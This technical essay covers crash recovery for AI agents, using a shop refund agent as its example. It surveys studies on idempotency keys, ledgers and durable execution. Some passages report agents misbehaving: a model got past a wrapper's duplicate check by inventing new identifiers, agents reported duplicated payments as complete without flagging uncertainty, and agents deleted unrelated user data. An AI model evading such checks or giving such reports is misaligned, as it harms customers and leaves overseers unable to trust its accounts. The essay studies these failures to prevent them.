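Computer scientists call this difficulty the output commit problem. A program that returns to an earlier state cannot take back what it has already sent to the outside world. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats restarted AI agents as a new case of this problem and cites a 1985 paper on recovery.

Changes inside a single database are easier to undo. *Safe by Accident* (Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar, 2026) describes tests of code that language models had written for common business tasks. In one example, a function adds 50 to a customer's credit and then marks the order as refunded. The function was crashed between the two steps and run again. With the database library's default setting, both steps belong to one transaction, so the crash cancelled the credit and the second run refunded the customer once. With a setting that saves every step immediately,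 the customer got the credit twice.

A database transaction cannot undo a sent email. In tests by Mahmud and colleagues, 8% of the programs that worked normally and changed only a database were unsafe after a crash, even with the default setting. The figure was 60% for those that also did something outside the database, such as sending an email or writing a file. The tests used finished programs rather than live agents, but some agents, including those in Wactorz, run on code of this kind.

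The usual rule in crash recovery is to release output only when the program can no longer return to a state from before that output. To follow this rule, the refund agent would have to save its decision to pay in storage that survives a crash, and only then send the request.

A clean restart breaks this rule because it returns the agent to its initial state, from before it made any payments. An agent that resumes from a saved state keeps a payment's receipt only if it saved that state after the payment.

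### Erlang's cleanup crews

In March 2013, Tyron Zerafa asked on the Erlang mailing list how "let it crash" could work for functions with side effects, since Erlang has no way to roll them back. In *Let it crash + side effects*, Smith (2013) replied that it was probably best to avoid situations where a half-finished action does harm.

In Smith's approach, each process checks only the few outside conditions it needs and crashes if they don't hold. Other processes, which Smith calls a "cleanup crew," monitor the outside state and put it in order, so the workers never have to repair anything. Smith compares the crew to the operating system's routines for deleting temporary files. A program can leave such files behind when it crashes because those routines will remove them later.

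This works well for temporary files, since a cleanup process can find them all and deleting an old one rarely does harm. A payment is harder to clean up. The cleanup process would have to check the payment service's records as well as the shop's, and then decide which payments were mistakes. Two payments of 40 euros would be correct if a customer had returned two identical kettles. The process would also need a way to reverse the mistaken payments.

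A restarted refund agent could also act on an outdated record. It would pay only if the shop's records showed the order as awaiting a refund. If its predecessor crashed after paying but before recording the payment, the records would still show that status, and the new agent would pay again. The cleanup process would have to correct the record before the new agent read it, but an OTP supervisor restarts a failed child immediately.

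Even a successful reversal may not undo everything. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of a supplier who acts on an offer before the sender withdraws it. Similarly, the shop's customer might read that the refund is on its way and spend the money on a toaster, and taking back the second 40 euros would not undo that purchase.

Smith's answer therefore leaves the programmer to define a clean state and decide how to restore it, which is most of the problem for the shop.

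### Idempotency keys

An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting an order's status to "refunded" is idempotent, but sending 40 euros is not. A caller can make a payment request behave as if it were idempotent by sending an identifier with it, called an idempotency key. The service carries out only one request with that key.

Suppose the refund agent sends its request with the key `refund-1234`, where 1234 is the order number. The payment service pays the refund and stores the key with the result. If the same request arrives again with that key, the service returns the stored result and does not pay again. Services that follow the rules of the payment company Stripe reject a repeated key if the request's details have changed, for example if the amount is now 35 euros (Li, 2026, *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*).

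If the new agent uses the same key, it doesn't need to know what happened to the first request. The table applies Liu and colleagues' comparison to the kettle refund.

| What happened to the first request | Second request with the same key | Second request with a new key |
|---|---|---|
| It failed for good | Customer gets 40 euros | Customer gets 40 euros |
| It is still in progress | Customer gets 40 euros | Customer gets 80 euros |
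| It succeeded, but the reply got lost | Customer gets 40 euros | Customer gets 80 euros |

The first request must also have carried the key, because a key sent only with the second request would have nothing to match. The service must still have the key stored when the second request arrives. Liu and colleagues assume in their tests that a service keeps keys for 24 hours. If the shop's machine failed on Monday and came back on Wednesday, such a service would treat the old key as new and pay again.

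A key also protects the shop only at the service that received it. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) describes 60 test restarts of agents that could use more than one supplier for the same action. All 60 eventually reported success, but 25 contained duplicates. In one set-up, the agent's software kept its state only in memory and crashed after an action took effect but before the reply. Every time, it then repeated the action at a different supplier, even when each supplier filtered out repeated requests. The shop could refund a customer twice in this way if the first agent refunded the card and the replacement chose a bank transfer. The tests used deliberately chosen combinations of settings, so the share with duplicates does not estimate how often this happens in practice.

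Mahmud and colleagues told the models that their email service would ignore repeated sends with the same key, but many of the programs the models wrote sent the email without a key. A crash after sending the email but before recording it therefore led to a second email.

### A new key after each restart

An ordinary program that computes the key from the order number gets `refund-1234` every time. A language model usually writes the whole tool call, including any identifier. After a restart, it writes the call again and may generate `kettle-refund-1` or a new random string instead. The payment service then treats the call as a new request.

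Zheng and colleagues explain that existing protections assume a caller will repeat its request exactly. Even with random sampling switched off, small rounding differences in the hardware can change what a model writes. (An ordinary program has the same weakness if it picks a random key and keeps it only in memory.)

In their example, an agent transfers $500 to Bob. The agent generates a random reference number, and the bank makes the transfer. Another service then returns a malformed response, which crashes the agent. The agent framework restores it to a saved state from before the transfer. The agent generates a different reference number, so the bank finds no match and sends another $500, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

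Zheng and colleagues tested whether restoring an agent could repeat a bank transfer. They used Claude Code, running the open model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. They saved the agent's state just before the transfer. All ten runs with a restore produced a duplicate transfer, and none of the ten runs without a restore did.

Ten runs with one fairly small model are not enough to estimate how often restored agents pay twice in practice, and the researchers chose the worst moment to save the state. But the bank's duplicate check worked correctly and still let the second payment through every time, because the agent supplied a new number. A clean restart would not make the agent more likely to reuse the old number, since the agent would have even less of the conversation to work from.

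They also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that ensured each tool call took effect exactly once. Users of the automation tool n8n had reported repeated charges after retries, and users of the agent framework CrewAI had reported emails going out twice.

A larger count comes from Rubicon, a 2026 study of crash recovery in agents by Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) reports that the agents in that study wrote a new key in 29 of 66 recoveries (44%). The same study included 30 live runs, in which duplicates could go unnoticed because the agents reported the task as complete. It also found that a well-known agent benchmark's scoring program accepted a duplicated refund.

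Agents that keep their conversation are much better at reusing the original key. Li counted 432 retries with that key, none of which caused a duplicate, and only 2 with a changed key. The original key was still in those agents' context, so they could copy it.

A model can have the right key in its context and still fail to use it. Liu and colleagues told three of OpenAI's models that a request had timed out, and gave them the valid key. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra reused it every time. GPT-5.6 Luna did too, except when the prompt also contained an invalid key labeled "Candidate recovery key". In 40 decisions with both keys present, Luna used the valid key in 10, retried with the invalid one in 11, and left the problem unresolved in 19. A refund agent working through 40 returns might have many keys in its context, so a weaker model could plausibly make a similar mistake.

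### Errors that don't crash the agent

*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, by Trofimov and Novikov, examines failures that occurred naturally, unlike the crashes Zheng and colleagues caused on purpose. It uses recorded runs from AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps for shopping, email, payments and other purposes. Agents there act by writing blocks of Python code. One block might add a product to a cart, save a delivery address and place an order. If the order fails, the product and the address are already in the app's database. The agent receives an error message, rewrites the block and runs it again.

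In these cases, code the agent had written raised an ordinary error, and the agent kept running with its conversation intact. No process had crashed, so an Erlang supervisor would have had nothing to restart. But the agent still needed to know how much of the work had already taken effect, just as a restarted agent would.

Among 13,988 runs, Trofimov and Novikov found 1,897 blocks that had failed after at least one call that changes data. In 71% of them, the agent issued those calls again. Repeating a call is sometimes harmless or even necessary, so they picked 200 failures at random, half of them from models released before 2025, and replayed each run. They saved the databases before the failed block, after it and at the end of the run.

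The databases confirmed that 145 of the 200 failed blocks had changed something. Trofimov and Novikov define a recovery as harmful if the agent then made a change that the task did not allow. Of the 145 cases, 143 could be judged, and 30 of those were harmful. Older models are more common in the full set of failures than in the sample. After correcting for this, Trofimov and Novikov estimate that 24.6% of confirmed partial executions led to a harmful recovery (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%).

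Of the 30 harmful recoveries, 20 repeated an action that had already taken effect. Another four deleted data unrelated to the task, in some cases by emptying a shopping cart that the user had filled before the run. The remaining six made a new mistake, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for. In all 30 cases, the harm was still there when the run ended.

Looking for repeated calls would therefore miss much of the harm. Trofimov and Novikov tested a simple rule for this on all the sampled failures they could judge, including those where the databases had not confirmed a change. It found 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all harmful recoveries. At the shop, a check for double refunds would not detect that a restarted agent had refunded the wrong customer.

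They don't claim that the failed block caused every mistake, since an agent can also order the wrong product when nothing has gone wrong. Two language models labelled the outcomes of the 200 cases and agreed in 169 of them on whether there was a harmful action. An author reviewed the disagreements and every case labelled harmful.

Most of the cases came from old or small models. The small open model gpt-oss-20b accounts for 77 of the 143 cases, and GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B account for another 56. Only 9 of the 200 sampled failures came from models released in 2026. The rate was 30% for models from before 2025 and 15% for later ones, but most of the later group came from gpt-oss-20b, so the difference is weak evidence of progress. Almost all the confirmed cases also involved the shopping app. The estimate of 24.6% is therefore a poor guide to how often a current model would make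 such a mistake with refunds.

However, these agents had an advantage over an agent after a clean restart because they could still see the code that had failed and the error message. A new refund agent would have neither, and would have to work out what its predecessor had done from the shop's records and the payment service.

### Keys from the model or from the request

Trofimov and Novikov also tested whether idempotency keys would have helped. They replayed 17 of the failures up to the error and let gpt-oss-20b continue from there. The model could make its calls through a software wrapper that prompted it for an identifier for each action. If the model reused an identifier with the same details, the wrapper returned the stored result instead of repeating the action.

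Of the 17 continuations, 6 were harmful without the wrapper and 5 were harmful with it. The model often bypassed the wrapper, so in another version the software rejected every change that did not go through it. This prevented the bypassing, but 7 continuations were harmful. With so few cases, these differences could easily be chance, and Trofimov and Novikov conclude that identifiers supplied by the model gave no detectable benefit.

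The model usually got around the protection by giving the same action a new identifier. In a separate test, the researchers assigned identifiers to the calls made before the error. The wrapper reported a conflict three times when the model repeated completed work, and each time the model got past it by choosing a new identifier. A refund agent that behaved this way would treat the payment service's protection as an error to work around.

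The software could instead derive the key from the request, so that two requests with the same contents get the same key. Trofimov and Novikov checked which past calls would have matched under this scheme, but did not run agents with it. In 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, depending on how strictly they compared the contents, every harmful call would have matched an earlier one. This is an upper limit, because an agent might have changed its request after a refusal. None of the six recoveries with new mistakes would have matched completely, because the first wrong order had no earlier order to match.

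In 30 of the confirmed cases, the same method would also have matched calls that the task needed. For example, an agent that has emptied its cart may have to add the same product again for the next order. Refunds for the shop's two identical kettles have the same problem. If each request contains only the customer's name and 40 euros, the second looks like a repeat of the first, and the customer is refunded for only one kettle.

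## Making external actions safe to restart

The shop can give each refund an identifier when the owner approves it, and have the harness send that identifier as the idempotency key. Neither the model nor the contents of a request can reliably supply the key.

### Keys from the harness

Suppose the owner approves refunds for two identical kettles on order 1234, and the shop records the refunds as `refund-1234-a` and `refund-1234-b`. The refund agent's model writes a payment request, and the harness adds the key before sending it, replacing any key the model wrote. If the refund identifier is among the agent's start arguments, every replacement agent gets it too.

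Temporal, a platform for programs that have to survive crashes, already has identifiers that can serve as keys. Its *Activity Definition* recommends combining the identifier of the program's run with that of the step, because neither changes when Temporal retries the step. On AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, programmers can use a random key if they generate it in a step whose result the platform records. According to AWS's *Idempotency and retries*, a key generated anywhere else changes when the program runs again.

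Both methods protect retries only within one run. If the orchestrator abandons a run and starts another for the same refund, the second run has a new key and could issue the refund again. An identifier from the shop's own records avoids this problem because it stays the same across runs.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) computes the key from the agent's identifier, the action's type and contents, and the time rounded to an interval. This needs no record of approvals, but it could go wrong for the shop in two ways. If both kettle refunds fall in the same interval, they get the same key. If an agent crashes shortly before an interval ends, its replacement may compute a different key and pay again.

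The protection a key gives depends on how the service handles it. In version 1 of its API, Stripe saves its reply to the first request with a given key and returns that reply to every repeat, even if it was a server error. A refund agent that repeats a failed request with the same key can therefore keep getting the same error. It should look up the refund or ask a person, because a new key wouldn't protect against paying twice. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* adds that version 1 keys may be deleted once they are 24 hours old. In version 2, Stripe tries to finish failed work when the client repeats the request.

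### A ledger written before sending

Idempotency keys make a second request harmless, but after a crash the shop still has to find out which refunds it had started. It can look them up in an effect ledger, a durable record of which external actions the software intended, sent and confirmed. The harness saves each entry before it sends the request, as is usual in crash recovery.

*Agent libOS* describes a fixed sequence for such actions. In the kettle example, the harness first saves an entry saying that it intends to pay 40 euros for `refund-1234-a`. It then checks that the owner's approval still holds and sends the request. Finally, it records the outcome as committed, failed or unknown. If the harness crashes along the way, the saved entry narrows down what could have happened.

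| Ledger entry after the crash | What may have happened | What the harness can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | The harness has not sent a request | Begin the refund |
| Intended, and certainly not sent | The harness has not sent a request | Send the request |
| Possibly sent, with no outcome | The customer may have the money | Find out, or resend with the same key |
| Committed | The customer has the money | Mark the order as refunded |

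For the case in the third row, *Agent libOS* is stricter than the table and never resends automatically. If a programmer has written a lookup for that service, the system uses it to check what happened. Otherwise the outcome stays unknown, and the operator sees that the task needs attention.

AWS lets programmers choose how strictly to keep this order. By default, its software starts saving a record that a step has begun, runs the step without waiting for the save to finish, and runs it again after an interruption. With the stricter setting, it waits until the record is saved, and after an interruption it reports an error instead of running the step again. The programmer also has to turn off retries, because an ordinary retry rule would respond to that error by repeating the payment.

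### The error kernel

Erlang programmers call the part of a system that has to be correct the error kernel. According to the programming rules of LFE, a Lisp dialect for Erlang's virtual machine, identifying this part is a basic element of system design. "Let it crash" suits the rest of the system because the kernel survives.

The error kernel should contain the shop's ledger and the code that writes its entries, adds the keys and sends the requests, but not the models. The record of the refund agent's payments then remains even if the agent crashes, misreads a page or loses its context. If the ledger were kept in the agent's context, it would disappear just when the replacement agent needed it.

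The software making the call has to keep the record because the payment service and the shop don't share a database transaction, according to *Durability and failure*, Akka's guide to its own product.

The entries should be on disk, since Erlang deletes a process's in-memory tables when the process dies. The ledger process, which writes the entries, may still crash. If a `rest_for_one` supervisor starts it before the refund agent, the supervisor responds to a crash by stopping the refund agent too and restarting the ledger process first. If the disk is full, the harness should refuse to send anything. The shop would then pay no refunds that afternoon, which is better than paying refunds it has no record of.

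The payment service's password also has to stay inside the kernel because, like Zhu's expiring permissions, the ledger offers no protection if the agent has another way to pay. The kernel can't check whether a refund is right, so if the orchestrator approves the wrong amount, the ledger will record it.

### Asking the service what happened

When the ledger shows a request with no outcome, the obvious next step is reconciliation, which means asking the payment service what happened. Li tested how well this works when a model does it.

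Li's benchmark, LIMBO, simulates six services: billing, email, support tickets, social media, databases and software deployment. An agent receives a task, such as refunding a duplicate charge and sending an email about it. LIMBO then makes one of the agent's requests go wrong in one of twelve ways. A ledger that the agent can't see records what each service did, so the scoring doesn't depend on the agent's report. Li ran 25,930 attempts, called episodes, with nine models and four harnesses.

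How often the six frontier models duplicated an action depended mainly on what a check could show them.

| What went wrong | What the agent saw | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The service acted, but its reply got lost | A timeout, then evidence of the action if it checked | 0.5% |
| The request was still in progress and took effect 90 seconds later | A timeout, then usually nothing if it checked | 56% |
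| The network delivered the request twice | An ordinary success message | 74% |

In the first case, the frontier models nearly always checked before repeating an action, while the two weakest models in Li's pooled results duplicated 18% of these actions. A misleading server error was harder to handle. The frontier models duplicated actions in 8% of episodes, and the weaker two did so in 47%.

In the second case, the agents looked for the action, found nothing and sent the request again before the first had finished. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating a request created a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using services whose listings take time to update, and they did not wait long enough because they counted that delay from the error rather than from when the first request would finish.

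The third case gives an agent no reason to check at all. Only a key on the first request can prevent the duplicate.

### Why checking can't be enough

Li proves that no policy based on checking alone can handle every slow request. Suppose a payment service doesn't accept idempotency keys, and a refund request times out. The request may be lost, or it may still be in progress. The agent can't tell which, because it sees a timeout either way and its lookups find nothing unless the refund goes through.

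Any policy that always completes the refund when the first request is lost must eventually send a second request, because nothing else will pay the customer. T is the longest it takes to resend, and λ is the delay before a payment appears in the service's listing. If the first request isn't lost but takes longer than T + λ, the agent will have seen exactly the same things by the time it resends as if the request had been lost. So it also resends while the first request is still in progress, and the customer gets 80 euros.

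For example, if an agent's policy is to always resend within ten minutes and the listing is two minutes behind, the agent pays twice whenever the first request takes more than twelve minutes. A better model would not prevent this, because the proof depends only on what the agent can observe.

Without a key, the agent can leave the refund unfinished and ask a person. If the service is one of the few that publish a guaranteed time limit for finishing every request, the agent can instead wait for that time plus the listing delay, then check whether the refund went through.

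Li's second proof shows why keys work. Suppose the service carries out each key at most once and returns the original result to repeats, and the agent resends with the same key until it gets a confirmation. Every copy of the request has the same key, including one that is still in progress and one that the network has duplicated, so at most one copy pays. The agent doesn't stop before a confirmation arrives, so at least one pays. The customer therefore receives exactly one refund. (If the service handles a batch of actions under one key, it also has to resume an interrupted batch where it stopped.)

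The proof assumes that the service never deletes a key. If it does, the harness can use the ledger to determine when to stop relying on a key, because the ledger records when the harness first sent the request.

### Waiting compared with keys

Li also tested a program that intercepted each repeated request, waited a set time, checked whether the action had already happened, and let the request through only if it hadn't. When every slow request took 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds produced exactly one action in 99% of episodes, compared with 93% for keys, even when a program added missing keys.

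The result changed when the delays varied between 40 seconds and two hours. Waiting five minutes gave 67%. Waiting an hour gave 84%, but the average episode then lasted 50 simulated minutes. Keys gave 94% in a minute and a half. Li chose this spread of delays, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about any real payment service, but any finite wait will miss requests that take longer.

In LIMBO's original services, only 2 of the 11 kinds of action that are unsafe to repeat accept a key, and Li suspects that many real services do worse. When Li changed the services so that all 11 accepted one, four models attached keys in 98% of episodes, and the share of episodes with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. That share fell from 61% to 9% for slow requests and from 74% to 7% for double deliveries.

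Most of the remaining duplicates among slow requests came from agents that sent the first request without a key. Their retries created a duplicate 68% of the time, while retries with the original key never did. This supports having the harness assign the key before the first request. Li recommends that the harness also replace any new key the model supplies for a retry, but did not test this.

### Where agents and harnesses made things worse

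Agents duplicated 13% of the actions they couldn't look up and about 30% of the keyless actions they could. When no lookup was available, the frontier models asked the human operator, who knew the answer, in 87% of episodes. When a lookup was available, they relied on it even if it was out of date. The shop should therefore not assume that an empty listing means it is safe to pay.

One of Li's safety programs reduced this caution further. The model was told that the program would check before allowing any identical retry, but this check also could not detect a request in progress. With the program in place, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in 3% of episodes with slow requests, down from 12%, and its duplicates in those episodes rose from 50% to 71%.

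The most damaging harness silently retried failed requests up to three times. This lowered the share of episodes with exactly one of each required action from 72% to 50%, because every lost reply caused a duplicate action before anything reached the model. Apart from such retries, the choice of harness made little difference. GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI produced duplicates in 27% to 30% of episodes, compared with 26% for a minimal harness.

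The agents also gave no useful warning. In 90% of the 1,279 episodes with a duplicate in Li's main experiment, the agent reported that it had completed the task, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. A shop owner reading these reports would have no reason to look for a second payment, so the owner needs to compare the ledger with the payment service's records rather than rely on the agent's summary.

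These figures come from simulated services, and each task told the agent to perform every action exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% in cases where a check could show whether the action had already happened. A shop whose instructions don't mention duplicates might see more of them than Li's main results suggest.

### What each safeguard adds

A system can avoid repeating actions and still not know what happened. Xu showed this by removing safeguards one group at a time from a program that carries out agents' actions. The complete version had a ledger, keys that the target system honoured, and reconciliation after a crash. It repeated no actions in 200 tests, while each simple version repeated 117 in the same tests.

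Xu then switched off reconciliation and kept the rest. The program still did not repeat any actions, but in all 100 tests where it crashed just after an action took effect, it could not determine the outcome. In the shop example, the customer would have the 40 euros, but the refund would stay open until somebody looked into it.

Removing the ledger and its related functions also caused no duplicates, because the target system still honoured the keys. However, in all 170 applicable tests, the action took effect but the program had no final record of it. Recovery succeeded in 200 of 300 tests, compared with all 300 for the complete version. Xu removed several functions together, so the test doesn't show which mattered most.

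The keys prevent a second payment, the ledger shows which payments are in doubt, and reconciliation resolves them when the service can report what happened. The shop needs all three to get both the right number of payments and correct records.

The complete version performed about one seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. On the Windows machine, the rate fell from about 21 a second to 3. That slowdown would seriously hurt a busy payment company, but the shop could still send all 40 refund requests in under 15 seconds, and its agents spend far longer waiting for models to respond.

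A faulty disk caused more trouble. When Xu made the program's attempts to save evidence fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved, because the program would not mark an action complete without that evidence. This is the right choice for payments, provided that somebody reviews the unresolved actions.

Xu's tests produced no duplicates, but they ran on one machine at a time against a target that Xu had built, and they reused the same 24 cases many times. They therefore don't establish a failure rate for real systems, where a payment service might lose a key or return the wrong result for a lookup.

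### Replaying recorded results

With durable execution, the platform saves the result of every step the agent completes, not just external actions. After a crash, it reruns the program from the beginning, using the saved results instead of repeating those steps. It resumes normal execution at the first step without a saved result.

A model may give a different answer when it is asked again, so *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes logging every model output as well as every tool response. The shop's restarted agent would then read its earlier decision to refund the card, and the 40-euro receipt, from the log rather than asking the model again and possibly getting a bank transfer as the answer.

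Even with replay, a system can pay a customer twice. In Temporal, a process called a worker carries out each step, and Temporal records the step only when the worker reports back. If the worker refunds a customer and crashes before reporting, Temporal runs the step again. Temporal guarantees that a step will be "observed as completed exactly once", but the step may have run several times, so the history can show one refund when the customer has received two. Temporal therefore tells programmers to make these steps safe to repeat.

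Smaller steps also make restarts safer. If a single step looks up the order, pays the refund and updates the shop's records, Temporal repeats the payment when the update fails. If these are three separate steps, Temporal repeats only the update.

*Nexus* (Nexilume Research, 2026), which describes a platform for running agents, measured both sides of this gap. Each test run added six records to an outside service, one per stage. In the first test, the researchers killed a worker after the platform had saved the result of the third stage. Each run produced six duplicate records without saved results and none with them. Saving the results added about 0.9 seconds to a run without failures.

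The second test killed the agent after the outside service had added the third record but before the platform had saved the result. The totals cover six runs for each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Duplicate records in six runs |
|---|---|
| No saved results | 18 |
| Saved results, and a pause before the caller asked for a retry | 6 |
| Saved results, with automatic recovery | 6 |
| Saved results, and a service that recognized repeats | 0 |

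The saved results prevented the agent from repeating the first two stages, but only the service could prevent it from repeating the third. Pausing is not enough either, as the second row shows. The platform stopped for at least 30 seconds and left the decision to the caller, but the caller asked for a retry and the record appeared twice. If the shop's owner is told that a refund is in doubt and presses "try again" without checking, the customer gets 80 euros.

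All 24 runs in the second test ended with the correct final output. A check of the output alone would have missed every duplicate.

Developers should also test whether a framework reuses saved results after both planned pauses and crashes, because it may do so only after pauses. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) reports tests of LangGraph, a widely used agent framework. Version 1.2.9 reused a completed task's result after a planned pause for human input, but after a crash it ran the completed task again, even though the result was saved in the database.

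### When permission has changed

A perfect replay can also restore an approval that the owner has since withdrawn. *Permission to Retry* (Marla and Bhatnagar, 2026) studied this risk together with that of duplicates by putting one refund through 42 scenarios under each of four recovery policies, without using language models. The payment service supported keys in some scenarios, only lookups in others, and neither in the rest. In some scenarios, the owner also withdrew permission to pay before the restart.

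| Policy after a crash | Scenarios handled correctly | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Resend with a new key | 30 of 42 | 12 duplicate refunds |
| Check permission, then resend with a new key | 36 of 42 | 6 duplicate refunds |
| Resend with the original key | 31 of 42 | 9 duplicates where the service didn't recognize keys or had forgotten this one, and 6 resends that broke the permission rule |
| Look up the first request and never resend | 42 of 42 | None, but 6 refunds stayed unresolved |

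Checking permission prevented some duplicates only because it stopped some retries. Reusing the original key for a retry prevented duplicates if the service recognized the key, but did not check whether the owner still wanted the refund. If the first request had been lost, resending it would make a payment the owner had already forbidden.

The last policy can also work after the shop withdraws permission to pay, because looking up a payment needs only permission to read, which the shop can leave active. The harness can then find out that the 40 euros went through before the change and correct the records.

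The perfect score is partly due to the choice of scenarios. None of them included a request that was lost after being sent, a case in which a policy of never resending leaves the customer unpaid. Marla and Bhatnagar also wrote the policies, the simulated payment service and the scoring program. The results were identical on LangGraph and Temporal, as expected, since the same recovery code ran on both.

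If a service reliably honours keys, the shop can combine the last two policies. The harness looks up the first request. If it finds nothing, it resends the request with the original key, but only if the service still stores that key and the owner's approval is still valid.

### Restart rules for the shop

AWS advises programmers to match the restart rule to the action. It recommends automatically repeating reads, and writes that have a key, but attempting a card payment or text message only once if it can't have a key. Akka leaves a payment with an unknown outcome for a person to handle. The table extends this advice using the results above. Its rules are inferred from that evidence, and nobody has tested the full set on working agents.

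| Action | Rule after a crash | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Only reads data | Restart freely, within the restart limit | Looking up an order |
| Has the same result when repeated | Restart and repeat, if the action is still wanted | Marking an order as refunded |
| Accepts a key that the service still stores | Check the approval, then restart with the same key | Sending 40 euros |
| Has no key, but the service guarantees a maximum processing time and offers a reliable lookup | Wait that long, check, and repeat only if the action is missing and still approved | A bank transfer with a published time limit |
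| Is irreversible, with no usable key | Stop and ask a person, unless the ledger proves that the harness never sent it | Sending an email |

Under these rules, the order reader can stay permanent and the refund agent transient. If the key is more than 24 hours old, the refund moves from the third row to the last. The shop should check whether its payment service can tie a refund to the original charge. LIMBO's billing service does this and rejects a second refund of the same charge, which puts the refund in the second row.

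The email agent is the hardest to restart. In LIMBO, the mail service accepts no keys, and the folder of sent mail can be two minutes behind. The shop can reduce the problem by having the agent only write the text and the harness send it through the ledger. A supervisor can then restart the agent freely, and a crash needs human attention only if it happens between sending the email and recording the result.

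The same separation helps with refunds. The model reads the order and proposes an amount, and the harness makes the payment. Most of an agent's running time then falls in the first row of the table, where a restart is safe and uses few resources.

If a duplicate still gets through, the shop may be able to compensate for it, for example by sending a correction. *Tracking State Footprints* proposes keeping a ledger of such compensations. A correction is also an external action, so it needs its own entry and, where possible, its own key.

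The owner can also decide in advance which emails a person should check before they are resent. A second copy of "your refund is on its way" is a small nuisance, so the harness could resend it without asking. An email that contains a new 40-euro voucher should wait until someone can check it in the morning.
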